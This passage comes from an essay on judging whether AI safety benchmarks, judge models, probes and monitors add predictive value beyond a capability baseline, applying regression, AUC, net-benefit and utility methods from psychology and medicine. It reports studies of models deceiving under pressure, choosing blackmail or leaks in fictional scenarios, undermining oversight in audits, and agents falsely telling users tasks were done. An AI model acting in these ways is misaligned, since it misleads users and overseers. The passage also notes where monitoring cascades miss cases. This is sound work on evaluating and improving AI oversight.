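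That correlation is useful, but it cannot establish incremental validity because the study compared signals with a baseline without checking whether either predicted how models behave in use. Suppose, for example, that a capability score correlates 0.50 with safe behavior in deployment, and a lab is considering two benchmarks.

| | Correlation with capability | Correlation with the outcome | Correlation of benchmark and capability combined with the outcome |
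|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Benchmark B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Benchmark A looks like a case of safetywashing, yet it raises the correlation by 0.10 because the part of its score that capability doesn't explain helps predict the outcome. It even makes the capability score redundant. Benchmark B is almost independent of capability but adds nothing. A list of random numbers would also be independent of capability. Ren and colleagues similarly say that a low correlation with capability doesn't indicate a benchmark's quality.

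A low correlation can also come from a test that is too easy, like the single jailbreak prompt mentioned earlier. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark.

The correlation also depends on which models a study includes. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting the *Safetywashing* results, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations were not causal and might not persist in later models. The cause matters less to a lab that only wants to predict, but the correlation could fail for a very capable model released with little safety training.

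Later studies have found different relationships for different behaviors. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by some of the same researchers, separated honesty (whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure) from factual accuracy. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. Petrova and Burden scored 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors and found that a single component explained 60% of the variation. That component correlated 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined capability score, so they concluded that capability explains about half of the variance in general alignment. But only 19 models had both scores, so the true share could plausibly be from about 16% to 78%. Some of the unexplained variance may also be noise.

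Wang, Han and colleagues came closest to a test of incremental validity, because they had separate outcomes. They used two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, as the capability baseline. They predicted the ranks of both the safety score and the outcome from capability, then correlated the residuals. AgentHarm's correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, mentioned earlier, includes this adjustment. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with 19 models. AgentHarm therefore seems to add predictive value beyond capability for jailbreak resistance, but there is no good evidence that it does for blackmail and leaks. The jailbreak result is less surprising than it looks, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. It is also uncertain, because resampling by developer gave a range from 0.17 to 0.97.

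Capability was an unstable predictor in their data. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 across the original 21 models and −0.16 across 40, a change that could be due to chance. The baseline was also narrow, because neither knowledge test measures skill with tools. A benchmark that rewarded such skill could therefore appear to add information about safety when it was only measuring capability that the baseline missed.

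### When a simple test and an elaborate one agree

Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, also compared models from different developers. They drew 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Each of 15 models wrote a new final reply to every prompt, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether the reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of misbehaviors to look for. A model's score was the share of its replies flagged as misaligned. Most of the conversations were short, and 3% were only a greeting.

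Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, is much more elaborate. An auditor model simulates scenarios meant to provoke misbehavior such as deception or undermining oversight, and a judge model scores the transcripts. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) plotted models' scores from this kind of automated auditing, which he called "very imperfect" but the best alignment metric so far.

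Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. If there were no ties, eight models held the same place in both rankings, two differed by one place, and one differed by two. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models on Leike's plot from their release dates, so a few matches could be wrong.

For ranking these 11 models, each test adds almost nothing to the other. Petri's transcripts may still help an auditor find particular problems. The agreement concerns only the order of the models, not how often they misbehave. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's developers found that its absolute scores shifted with the mix of scenarios, while comparisons between models remained informative.

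Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. One is that ordinary chats reveal a broad safety trait, which also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The other is that common failures, such as hallucination or excessive compliance, largely determine Petri's overall score. In that case both tests measure general quality, and their agreement is little evidence about high-stakes behavior.

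Some of the agreement might arise because newer models do better on everything. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable. Ranking the 11 models by release date or capability would be a simple baseline for both tests, but Sheahan and Carroll did not report one. The use of judge models could also produce some of the agreement. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used judge models predicted how well they agreed better than whether they measured the same concept. Sheahan and Carroll got nearly the same ranking when they changed judges, but the replacement was another OpenAI model.

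A good first step would be to split up Petri's score. Petri rates transcripts on 38 dimensions, including how funny the model is, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used only eight that were relevant to misalignment and distinguished between models. If the ranking on high-stakes dimensions alone no longer matched WildChat's, common failures would be the more likely explanation. If it still matched, that wouldn't settle the question, because a model's ordinary mistakes might lead the judge to give it worse scores on every dimension.

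Separating the explanations properly requires two outcomes for the same models, neither labeled by the judges that produced the two rankings. One is the rate of ordinary failures in real use, such as invented facts, confirmed by human reviewers. The other is the rate of serious harmful actions in realistic agent tasks, such as disabling a monitor, recorded in system logs. If chats reveal a broad trait, the WildChat score should predict both rates, even among models of similar capability and age. If common failures drive Petri's overall score, both tests should predict ordinary failures well and harmful actions poorly, and Petri's high-stakes dimensions might predict harmful actions better than its overall score does.

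The harmful actions would be difficult to measure in recent models. Leike reports that agentic misalignment, such as blackmail, fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models can't be ranked on something none of them do. Older models vary much more. In Wang, Han and colleagues' fictional scenarios, o3-mini chose blackmail or leaking in 1% of decisions and Mistral Large in 85%. A study could include older models to get enough variation, but it would then have to adjust carefully for age and capability, and 11 models would be far too few for that.

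## Calculating how much the signal adds

Once a lab has outcomes and a baseline, it can compare predictions made with and without the signal. Calculating the difference is easy, but it is harder to tell a real improvement from one caused by chance, reused data or a noisy baseline.

### The two-step regression

Researchers usually use linear regression to predict an outcome on a continuous scale, such as a model's rate of misbehavior. They usually measure success by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. R² equals the square of the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. In the hiring example, work samples raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.63, so R² rose from 0.26 to 0.40.

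With one baseline score and one signal, three correlations are enough to work out R²:

R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

Here r1 is the baseline's correlation with the outcome, r2 is the signal's, and r12 is the correlation between the baseline and the signal. The baseline alone has an R² of r1², so the gain is the combined R² minus r1².

Suppose the baseline correlates 0.50 with the outcome and the signal correlates 0.40. The baseline alone has an R² of 0.25. The gain in R² from adding the signal depends on how strongly the signal correlates with the baseline.

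| Correlation between baseline and signal | Combined R² | Gain in R² | F with 50 cases | F with 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.374 | 0.124 | 9.3 | 38.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.266 | 0.016 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same signal adds about eight times as much when it barely overlaps with the baseline as when the two correlate at 0.60, and it adds nothing when they correlate at 0.80. The gain is zero whenever r2 equals r1 × r12, because the signal then predicts the outcome only through its overlap with the baseline. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) therefore questions whether medical researchers should choose new markers by individual performance alone.

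The last two columns show the F-test, which compares the gain with the variation that remains unexplained:

F = (gain in R² / number of signals added) / ((1 − combined R²) / (n − number of predictors − 1))

Here n is the number of cases, and the predictors include the baseline and the signal. A useless signal gives an F of about 1 on average. With one added signal, chance produces values above about 4 only 5% of the time. A gain of 0.016 is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of 50 and just significant in a sample of 200. A study would need about 370 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, compared with a little over 40 for the larger gain. Studies that treat each model as one case rarely have more than a few dozen cases, so they can reliably detect only large gains.

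*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 29 language models to test whether scores on a machine-translated version of MMLU, an English knowledge test, help predict scores on tests written in the target language. The baseline used each model's size and its score on a reading test in that language. For Estonian school exams, adding the translated test score raised R² by 0.024, and the evidence for this small gain was strong. For a quiz about Swedish people and events, the gain was larger (0.035) but not statistically significant (p = 0.242).

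The F-test's formula explains the apparent contradiction. The Estonian baseline already had an R² of 0.954, and the translated test accounted for about half of the remaining variation. In the Swedish case, the reported p-value implies that roughly 60% of the variation was unexplained with all the predictors included. A gain in R² is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the baseline's R².

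Thellmann and colleagues took two further precautions that an AI lab could copy. They resampled the 29 models 5,000 times to get a range of plausible gains. They also repeated each regression 17 times, leaving out one family of related models each time. For the Danish citizenship test, the gain stopped being significant when they left out the Cohere, Llama or Qwen family.

### Entry order and suppressors

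The order in which the predictors are entered doesn't change the combined R², but it does change how much of it is attributed to each one. In the example with a correlation of 0.60, the baseline explains 0.25 of the variation when entered first, and the signal adds 0.016. In the reverse order, the signal explains 0.16 and the baseline adds 0.106. The two share 0.144, which is attributed to whichever is entered first. The baseline goes first so that this shared part isn't counted as something the signal adds.

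Hunsley and Meyer express this overlap as the shared part divided by everything the signal predicts when used alone. In this example, the baseline already supplies 90% of what the signal predicts (0.144 / 0.16). When the signal and baseline correlate at only 0.10, the baseline supplies 23%.

Hunsley and Meyer also warn against stepwise regression, in which software adds whichever predictor most improves the fit in the current sample at each step, because the result tends to reflect chance patterns that will not recur. They do allow it within the baseline, so an analyst with a dozen old scores could let the software choose among those first and then add the new signal as a separate step. The risk is that the software drops a useful old score and the new signal gets credit for information that score already provided.

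The formula also shows how a suppressor works. If the signal is uncorrelated with the outcome, r2 is zero and the combined R² becomes r1² / (1 − r12²). In the earlier example of a judge biased toward long transcripts, suppose the judge's scores correlate 0.50 with the outcome and 0.60 with transcript length, and length is uncorrelated with the outcome. Adding length raises R² from 0.25 to 0.391, a gain of 0.141, which is larger than either gain from the signal with a validity of 0.40.

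The regression does this by giving length a negative weight, which subtracts the judge's bias. A signal that does predict the outcome can also act as a suppressor. If the overlap in the first example rose from 0.80 to 0.90, the signal would get a negative weight and the gain would increase from zero to 0.013. Such gains need checking on new data, because they depend on a particular flaw in the baseline. The length correction could become useless or harmful if the lab switched to a judge without that bias.

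### Measures for yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is whether misbehavior occurred, analysts usually replace linear regression with logistic regression, which gives each case a probability of misbehavior. They still fit the model twice, with and without the signal, and can measure the improvement in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test | 2 × (log-likelihood with the signal − log-likelihood without it) | Shows whether there is a gain, not whether it is large |
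| Change in log loss | Log loss without the signal − log loss with it | Has no intuitive scale |
| Change in AUC | AUC with the signal − AUC without it | Averages over thresholds no lab would use |
| Change in detections | Share of bad cases caught with the signal − share caught without it, at the same false positive rate | Describes only one threshold |

The likelihood is the probability a regression gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. Log loss is based on the same probabilities. For each case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and these values are averaged over all cases. If a transcript turns out to contain misbehavior, a prediction of 10% has a log loss of 2.30 and a prediction of 40% has a log loss of 0.92. In the data used for fitting, the likelihood-ratio statistic equals 2n times the drop in log loss from adding the signal, where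 n is the number of cases. If one added signal is useless, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. A drop of 0.002 across 1,000 transcripts gives a statistic of 4.0, which is significant at the 5% level even though the improvement is tiny.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends log loss, among others, for comparing models on the same data. The correct probabilities give the best expected log loss, so exaggerating predictions cannot improve it on average. The AUC depends only on how the cases rank, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even if no case then reached the lab's alarm threshold.

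The change in detections is the easiest measure to explain to someone who runs a monitor. The analyst sets separate thresholds for the baseline and the combination so that each flags, say, 1% of harmless cases, and counts the bad cases each one catches. Suppose that out of 200 bad transcripts the baseline catches 120 and the combination catches 134. To test the difference, the analyst needs to know which transcripts changed. If the combination caught 20 that the baseline missed, and missed 6 that the baseline caught, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time.

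The threshold can be uncertain. With 1,000 harmless transcripts, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate at that threshold could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixing an error rate in advance, because the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Their objection is weaker when a lab has a fixed number of reviewers, since that limits how many alarms it can handle.

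### The DeLong test and the reclassification index

Researchers often test a change in AUC with a method that DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 for comparing two separate diagnostic tests on the same patients. Medical researchers began using it on nested models, where one regression contains everything in the other plus a new marker, and got puzzling results. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) cites a study in which body mass index was a significant predictor of high-grade prostate cancer in the regression (p = 0.001), but the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not significant (p = 0.6).

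To find out which test was wrong, Vickers and colleagues simulated studies of 500 patients. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as it should. The DeLong test did so less than 1% of the time, but it was so conservative that it also missed many real effects. In one set of simulations with a useful marker, the likelihood-ratio test detected the effect 60% of the time and the DeLong test 10%.

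*Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) identifies two causes. The DeLong test assumes that each patient's score is independent of the others, but a regression calculates every score from weights fitted to all the patients. The test also assumes that a useless marker would lower the AUC about half the time. That rarely happens in the data used to fit the regression, because the marker's weight takes whichever sign improves the fit. Demler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2012. According to *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (Enserro and Miller, 2025), they found that the change in AUC for nested models is strongly skewed instead of following the bell curve that the test assumes.

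Statisticians disagree about whether the DeLong test works on new data. Seshan and colleagues say that it fails there too. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* argues that it is valid if researchers train both models, fix them, and then test them on independent cases. The two sides seem to be asking different questions. With fixed models, the test can show whether one trained combination ranks cases better than one trained baseline. It is a poor test of whether the marker contains any information, because a combination that gives a useless marker some weight will usually rank new cases slightly worse than the baseline. A lab deciding whether to install a particular probe usually wants to know whether the trained combination ranks cases better.

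Requiring both the likelihood-ratio test and the test of the change in AUC to be significant makes little sense. *Inference for the difference in the area under the ROC curve* (2017) explains that they test the same hypothesis, because a marker adds nothing to the regression exactly when it leaves the AUC unchanged. The likelihood-ratio test can settle whether there is a gain, and the change in AUC can then describe its size. Enserro and Miller recommend a percentile bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in that size. The analyst draws cases at random with replacement, recalculates the change many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If several cases come from one user or one model, the analyst should draw them together as a group.

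Dissatisfaction with the AUC also led to a measure that errs in the opposite direction. The AUC often barely moves when a baseline is already good, even if the new marker is significant. Pencina and colleagues therefore proposed the net reclassification index, which counts how many predictions move the right way when the marker is added:

index = (share of bad cases that move up − share that move down) + (share of harmless cases that move down − share that move up)

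Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, tested the index on a simulated group of 10,000 people with four markers that had no relation to the outcome. They fitted the regressions on 419 people and scored them on the other 9,581. Adding the markers made the predictions worse, lowering the AUC by 0.012, but the index was still positive and highly significant. Over 100 repetitions with different splits, the index showed a significant improvement in 62% of cases, and in 82% when it counted only moves across a fixed risk threshold. The change in AUC did not show a significant improvement in any repetition.

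The result is surprising because independent test data normally protect against this kind of error. The error probably arises because the index counts the direction of each move but ignores its size. In the published example, the regression with the useless markers also gave slightly more weight to the old baseline score. That extra weight could push bad cases up a little more often than harmless ones. The random markers added large errors in both directions, which would mostly cancel out in a simple count.

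In *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015) trace the problem to poorly fitting models and report that the AUC, the net benefit and the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) don't have it. Leening and colleagues, as described by Enserro and Miller, defend the index by pointing out that standard fitting methods make a regression's average prediction correct. But this is guaranteed only for the data used in fitting, and Pepe and colleagues found the problem in new data. An AI lab has no good reason to adopt the index, which Van Calster and colleagues leave off their short list of essential measures. That list includes the AUC and net benefit.

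### Keeping the final score separate

Overfitting occurs when a model learns chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. Adding even a column of random numbers to a regression will raise R² in the data used to fit it. With the baseline from the first example and 50 cases, the average increase would be 0.75/48, or 0.016. The smaller gain in the table is the same size, which is why its F was 1.0. Ten such columns would add about 0.16 on average.

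The problem is much worse for probes, because a language model can have thousands of activations at a single layer. With 4,000 activations and 1,000 transcripts, a linear probe can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A regression that combined the judge's ratings with the probe's readings on the transcripts used to train the probe would then put nearly all the weight on the probe. The F-test and likelihood-ratio test would not reveal the error, because the probe would count as one predictor instead of 4,000.

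Choosing among probes causes a similar problem even when each one is scored on new data. Suppose a team tries 20 unrelated, useless probes on 100 bad and 100 harmless transcripts. Each has an expected AUC of 0.5, but the best of the 20 will score about 0.58 on average. Probes from neighboring layers tend to give similar readings, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it does not disappear. The safest approach is to divide the data into three parts:

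1. Train the probe on the first part.
2. Use the second part to choose the layer and method, fit the weights that combine the probe with the baseline, and set the thresholds.
3. Score the baseline and the combination once on the third part, without refitting anything.

The baseline should go through the same steps. The gain on the third part can be negative, which means the combination does worse than the baseline alone. When the second part is too small to estimate weights well, equal weights are a reasonable choice, as they were for Cunningham and colleagues.

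Teams with little data often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, for example, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until each part has served as the test set. This is a sound way to estimate performance, but the ten results are not independent, because any two training sets share most of their cases. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 biomedical studies that compared models this way and found that 97% used tests that did not account for the dependence. In simulations where two models were equally good, the most common tests showed a difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised the rate to 77%, because the tests counted each repetition as new evidence.

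The DeLong test did no better. On one of their datasets, it gave false positives 21% of the time with one round of cross-validation and 77% of the time with 30. The test can therefore be far too lenient under cross-validation, although it can be far too cautious when researchers score nested models on the data used to train them. Zeng and colleagues propose a replacement, SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data in half to produce pairs of independent results. A lab with enough data can avoid the problem by keeping a separate test set.

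### When the baseline is noisy

A gain can pass every check so far and still be misleading if the baseline measures the right thing inaccurately. A second measure of the same thing will then improve the predictions and can look like a source of new information. Separate test data protect against chance patterns, but they don't prevent this mistake.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In a simulation of 120 days, adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the relationship between them. Adjusting instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt left a partial correlation of 0.33, because sales also reflected the temperature and captured some of what the ratings missed. Over 10,000 repetitions, sales appeared to add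 predictive value to the ratings 92% of the time.

The size of the effect follows from the formulas already given. Suppose two tests measure the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.70, and the trait correlates 0.50 with the outcome. Each test then correlates 0.50 × √0.70, or 0.418, with the outcome, so one test alone gives an R² of 0.175. The two tests correlate 0.70 with each other. Putting these numbers into the formula for two predictors gives:

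R² = (0.175 + 0.175 − 2 × 0.175 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.206

The second test adds 0.031 to R². With 200 cases, F would be about 7.7, which is clearly significant, even though the second test measures nothing that the first does not. Giving the first test twice, with fresh random errors each time, would also raise R² to 0.206, because averaging two measurements increases the reliability to 0.82. With more repetitions, R² would approach 0.25, the value for a perfect measurement of the trait.

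Larger samples make the mistaken conclusion more likely, because the gain is a real feature of the data and a bigger study detects it more reliably. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often researchers would wrongly conclude that two tests measure different things when both have a reliability of 0.80 and the trait correlates 0.50 with the outcome. With 300 people, the error rate was above 65%. The risk is usually greatest at moderate reliabilities, between about 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy measures rarely produce any significant result and very accurate ones leave little error for a second measure to correct.

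Measurement error in the baseline could account for the entire gain in this section's first example. There, the baseline correlated 0.50 with the outcome, the signal correlated 0.40 with the outcome, and the two correlated 0.60 with each other, for a gain of 0.016. If the baseline's reliability is 0.75, a perfectly measured version of it would correlate 0.577 with the outcome and 0.693 with the signal. The product of those two numbers is 0.40, which equals the signal's correlation with the outcome, so the gain would be zero. If the baseline and signal correlated only 0.10, the same correction would reduce the gain slightly, from 0.124 to 0.113. A small gain is therefore suspect when the signal overlaps heavily with the baseline.

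Thellmann and colleagues' results have the same weakness. Model size and one reading test measure general ability only roughly, so a translated knowledge test could add predictive value just by measuring general ability again. They partly addressed this by adding each model's score on the English version of the questions to the baseline. The translated test still added significantly in six of the seven comparisons. This makes general ability a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the English scores also contain some error.

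Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying traits and their measurement errors together. They compared these models with ordinary regressions, using data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, in 60 groups of behaviors. The two questionnaires' measures of extraversion often seemed to make separate contributions in the regressions, but almost never did in the structural models. Honesty-humility, which only one questionnaire measured, still added predictive value for some behaviors, so correcting for measurement error does not erase every gain. The method needs several measurements of each trait or an assumption about reliability. When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of values to see whether the conclusion changes.

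AI labs often have a simpler option that psychologists usually lack, which is to repeat the baseline. They can run a judge again and average its ratings, or use twice as many benchmark questions. The new signal then has to improve on the baseline more than the repetition does. In the example with two tests of one trait, adding the new signal and repeating the baseline each raise R² by 0.031. The improvement is real, and a lab may want it, but the signal's developer cannot claim to have found new information. If the new signal had raised R² to 0.25 and the repetition had raised it only to 0.206, the remaining 0.044 would need another explanation.

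The extra information might be about the trait or only about the baseline's mistakes. Running the same judge again doesn't remove its blind spots, so a different judge or a probe may add more than a repeated run. To find out which kind of information the probe provides, the lab can also add a second judge from another developer to the baseline and check whether the probe still improves the predictions.

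## Deciding whether the gain is worth its cost

A signal can clearly improve predictions and still not be worth adding. With a million labeled conversations, almost any real improvement will be statistically significant, but it is useful only if it changes what somebody does. If a new probe raises the estimated risk of a conversation from 2% to 4%, and reviewers read only conversations above 10%, they still won't read that one. But an improvement that barely moves the AUC can also halve the reviewers' work.

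### Base rates and selection ratios

Taylor and Russell (1939) argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* that a test can be more useful for hiring than its precision in predicting each person's score on the outcome suggests, because an employer only has to pick good applicants. Psychologists in the 1930s often judged tests by that precision, and by that standard a test with a validity of 0.50 was only 13% as good as a perfect one. Suppose half of a company's current employees are satisfactory. If it hires the 30% of applicants who score highest on a test with a validity of 0.50, 74% of the new employees will be satisfactory. If it hires only the top 10%, 84% will be. If it has to accept everyone, the test is useless at any validity.

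A test's value therefore depends on the base rate and the selection ratio (the share of candidates selected). The same reasoning applies when reviewers select transcripts to read. The table uses Taylor and Russell's figures to show what share of the selected transcripts would contain misbehavior if a new signal raised validity from 0.50 to 0.60.

| Share of transcripts read | Base rate 5%, validity 0.50 | Base rate 5%, validity 0.60 | Base rate 50%, validity 0.50 | Base rate 50%, validity 0.60 |
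|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 31% | 88% | 94% |
| 30% | 12% | 13% | 74% | 79% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% | 67% | 70% |
| 90% | 6% | 6% | 54% | 54% |

When 5% of transcripts are bad, the new signal helps reviewers find seven more bad transcripts per 100 read if they read only the highest-scoring 5%, but almost no extra ones if they read half. Taylor and Russell's tables assume that scores and outcomes follow bell curves, and their lowest base rate is 5%, far above the rate of serious misbehavior in ordinary use. For rarer outcomes, counting detections and false alarms directly is easier.

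### Putting a price on validity

Brogden proposed a way to express a test's value in money in 1949, and Cronbach and Gleser later added the cost of testing. Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility Analysis*, give the resulting Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula for the gain over hiring at random:

gain = Ns × SDy × r × (λ / p) − N × C

- Ns is the number of people hired, and N is the number of applicants.
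- SDy is the standard deviation of job performance in money, roughly how much more a worker at the 85th percentile is worth than an average one.
- r is the test's validity.
- p is the selection ratio, and λ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff score. Dividing λ by p gives the average test score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant.
- C is the cost of testing one applicant.

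To compare a new procedure with an old one, the employer replaces r with the difference in validity and C with the difference in cost. An employer who skips this step is comparing the new procedure with random hiring, which few employers use, and can badly overstate its value. *Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes* (Sturman and Judge, 1995) reanalyzed earlier studies of tests that employers might add to an interview. Comparing the tests with random hiring overstated the value of adding them by 84% on average. That figure is rough because the studies had not reported how strongly the tests correlated with the interview, so Sturman and Judge had to assume a range of correlations.

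Their data show that a small gain in validity can be worth more than it costs. A company hired about 20 secretaries a year from 600 applicants, SDy was about $6,000, and the people hired would score 2.23 standard deviations above average. Suppose an extra test raised validity by only 0.02 and cost $3 per applicant. In the first year, it would bring in 20 × $6,000 × 0.02 × 2.23, or $5,352, and cost $1,800.

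Hunsley and Meyer report that Schmidt and Hunter interpreted the rise in validity from 0.51 to 0.63 in the earlier hiring example as a 24% increase in utility, because the formula multiplies by r. The 24% figure is correct only before subtracting the cost of the work samples.

SDy is the hardest term to estimate. One common method is to ask supervisors what workers at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles are worth, but Cabrera and Raju report that supervisors often give very different answers. The formula would also suit AI labs poorly because it assumes that value rises in a straight line with the test score, whereas nearly all conversations are harmless and a few are disastrous.

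### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method for yes-or-no outcomes that doesn't need a price for everything. The user has to choose only a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. For a lab that would read at most 50 conversations to find one harmful one, the threshold is 2%. The net benefit of a monitor is then:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pt / (1 − pt)

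Here n is the number of cases and pt is the threshold probability. The last fraction converts false alarms into the same unit as detections. It follows from the rule, set out in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, that acting makes sense when the chance of a true case times the benefit of catching it exceeds the chance of a false alarm times its harm. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He therefore treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Since people disagree about how to weigh these harms, analysts plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which produces the decision curve.

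The choice between two monitors can depend on how many extra false alarms a lab would accept to catch one more case. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict, from the innocent-looking early steps of a task, that it would end in an unethical action. It adjusted the results to a base rate of 8% and called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical cases and at least 70% of its flags were correct. None of the models met both conditions. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical cases but raised essentially no false alarms. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but only 35% of its flags were correct. These figures imply about 9.5 extra false alarms for each extra case Gemma catches, so a lab that would accept ten should prefer Gemma.

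The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) considers a monitor that interrupts a model's reasoning when it suspects an error. With one model, more than 70% of the interruptions could be mistaken and accuracy would still improve. Llama 3.1 8B lost correct answers more often when wrongly interrupted, so at least 56% of the interruptions had to be correct for accuracy to improve.

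A gain in net benefit generally doesn't have to be statistically significant, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019). For example, someone choosing between two bus routes that have averaged 30 and 35 minutes should take the faster one, even if the difference is not significant. The 2008 paper advises more caution in replacing a well-accepted practice, because a decision-maker may want to be fairly sure of not making things worse, as a lab might before switching off a working monitor.

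### A rare-event example

Suppose a lab has a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000. Reviewers therefore read about 1,090 conversations, 8% of which are harmful. Adding a second signal halves the false alarms to about 500 without losing any detections, so 15% of the conversations reviewers read are harmful.

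If the monitor only flags conversations and doesn't score them, its AUC rises only from 0.9495 to 0.94975, but reviewers have 500 fewer conversations to read. The table gives the net benefit per million conversations, measured in harmful conversations found.

| Most conversations the lab would read to find one harmful one | Threshold | Monitor alone | Monitor and second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
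| 50 | 2% | 69.6 | 79.8 |
| 10 | 10% | −21.1 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 20% | −160 | −35 |

At a 2% threshold, the monitor is worth using alone, and adding the second signal is worth about as much as finding ten more harmful conversations. At 10%, using the monitor alone is worse than reviewing nothing, but adding the second signal makes the system worthwhile. At 20%, even the combination isn't worth the reviewers' time.

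These figures exclude the cost of the second signal. Suppose each review takes ten minutes and costs $10, so 500 fewer reviews save $5,000. Suppose also that the second signal is a judge model that costs two cents per conversation.

| | Judge reads all 1,000,000 conversations | Judge reads only the 1,090 flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing saved | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of the judge | $20,000 | $22 |
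| Net result | $15,000 loss | $4,978 gain |
| Highest price per conversation that breaks even | $0.005 | $4.59 |

The judge is affordable at about 900 times the price if it reads only flagged conversations, which is why some monitoring systems put a cheap probe first. However, it then can't find any of the 10 harmful conversations that the monitor missed. If reading everything would uncover five of them, each would cost about $4,000 in judge fees. A lab with a 2% threshold and $10 reviews values each discovery at $500, so it would find that too expensive, but the price could be well worth paying if the harm were a serious attack.

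The lab could also use the saved review time to check more flags, by lowering the first monitor's threshold. If the monitor then flagged 2,000 harmless conversations and the judge still removed half, reviewers would have about as much to read as before and would probably find more harmful cases. The lab would have to test this, because the judge may be less accurate on the extra flags.

A signal that works well on all conversations may also help little on flagged ones, since those already look suspicious. The lab should therefore measure the second signal's accuracy on flagged conversations, including how many real cases it dismisses. If the judge dismissed five of the 90 real cases along with the 500 false alarms, using it would be worthwhile only if catching each case was worth less than about $1,000.

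*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides a real example of a small gain that requires much more running time. The study examined customer-service agents that told users they had completed a task when the database showed they had not. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies took about a millisecond per transcript, while a judge model took about four seconds. When each flagged 10% of transcripts, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. Combining the two raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855.

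Advani calls the gain modest and says its value depends on whether the delay is acceptable. Its value also depends on how many more false claims reviewers would find in the same number of transcripts. If the judge read only the 10% that the classifier flagged, the average delay would fall to about 0.4 seconds. The judge could then help reviewers discard false alarms, which made up half of the flags, but it could not catch the 28% of false claims that the classifier missed.

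### How much a clean result can prove

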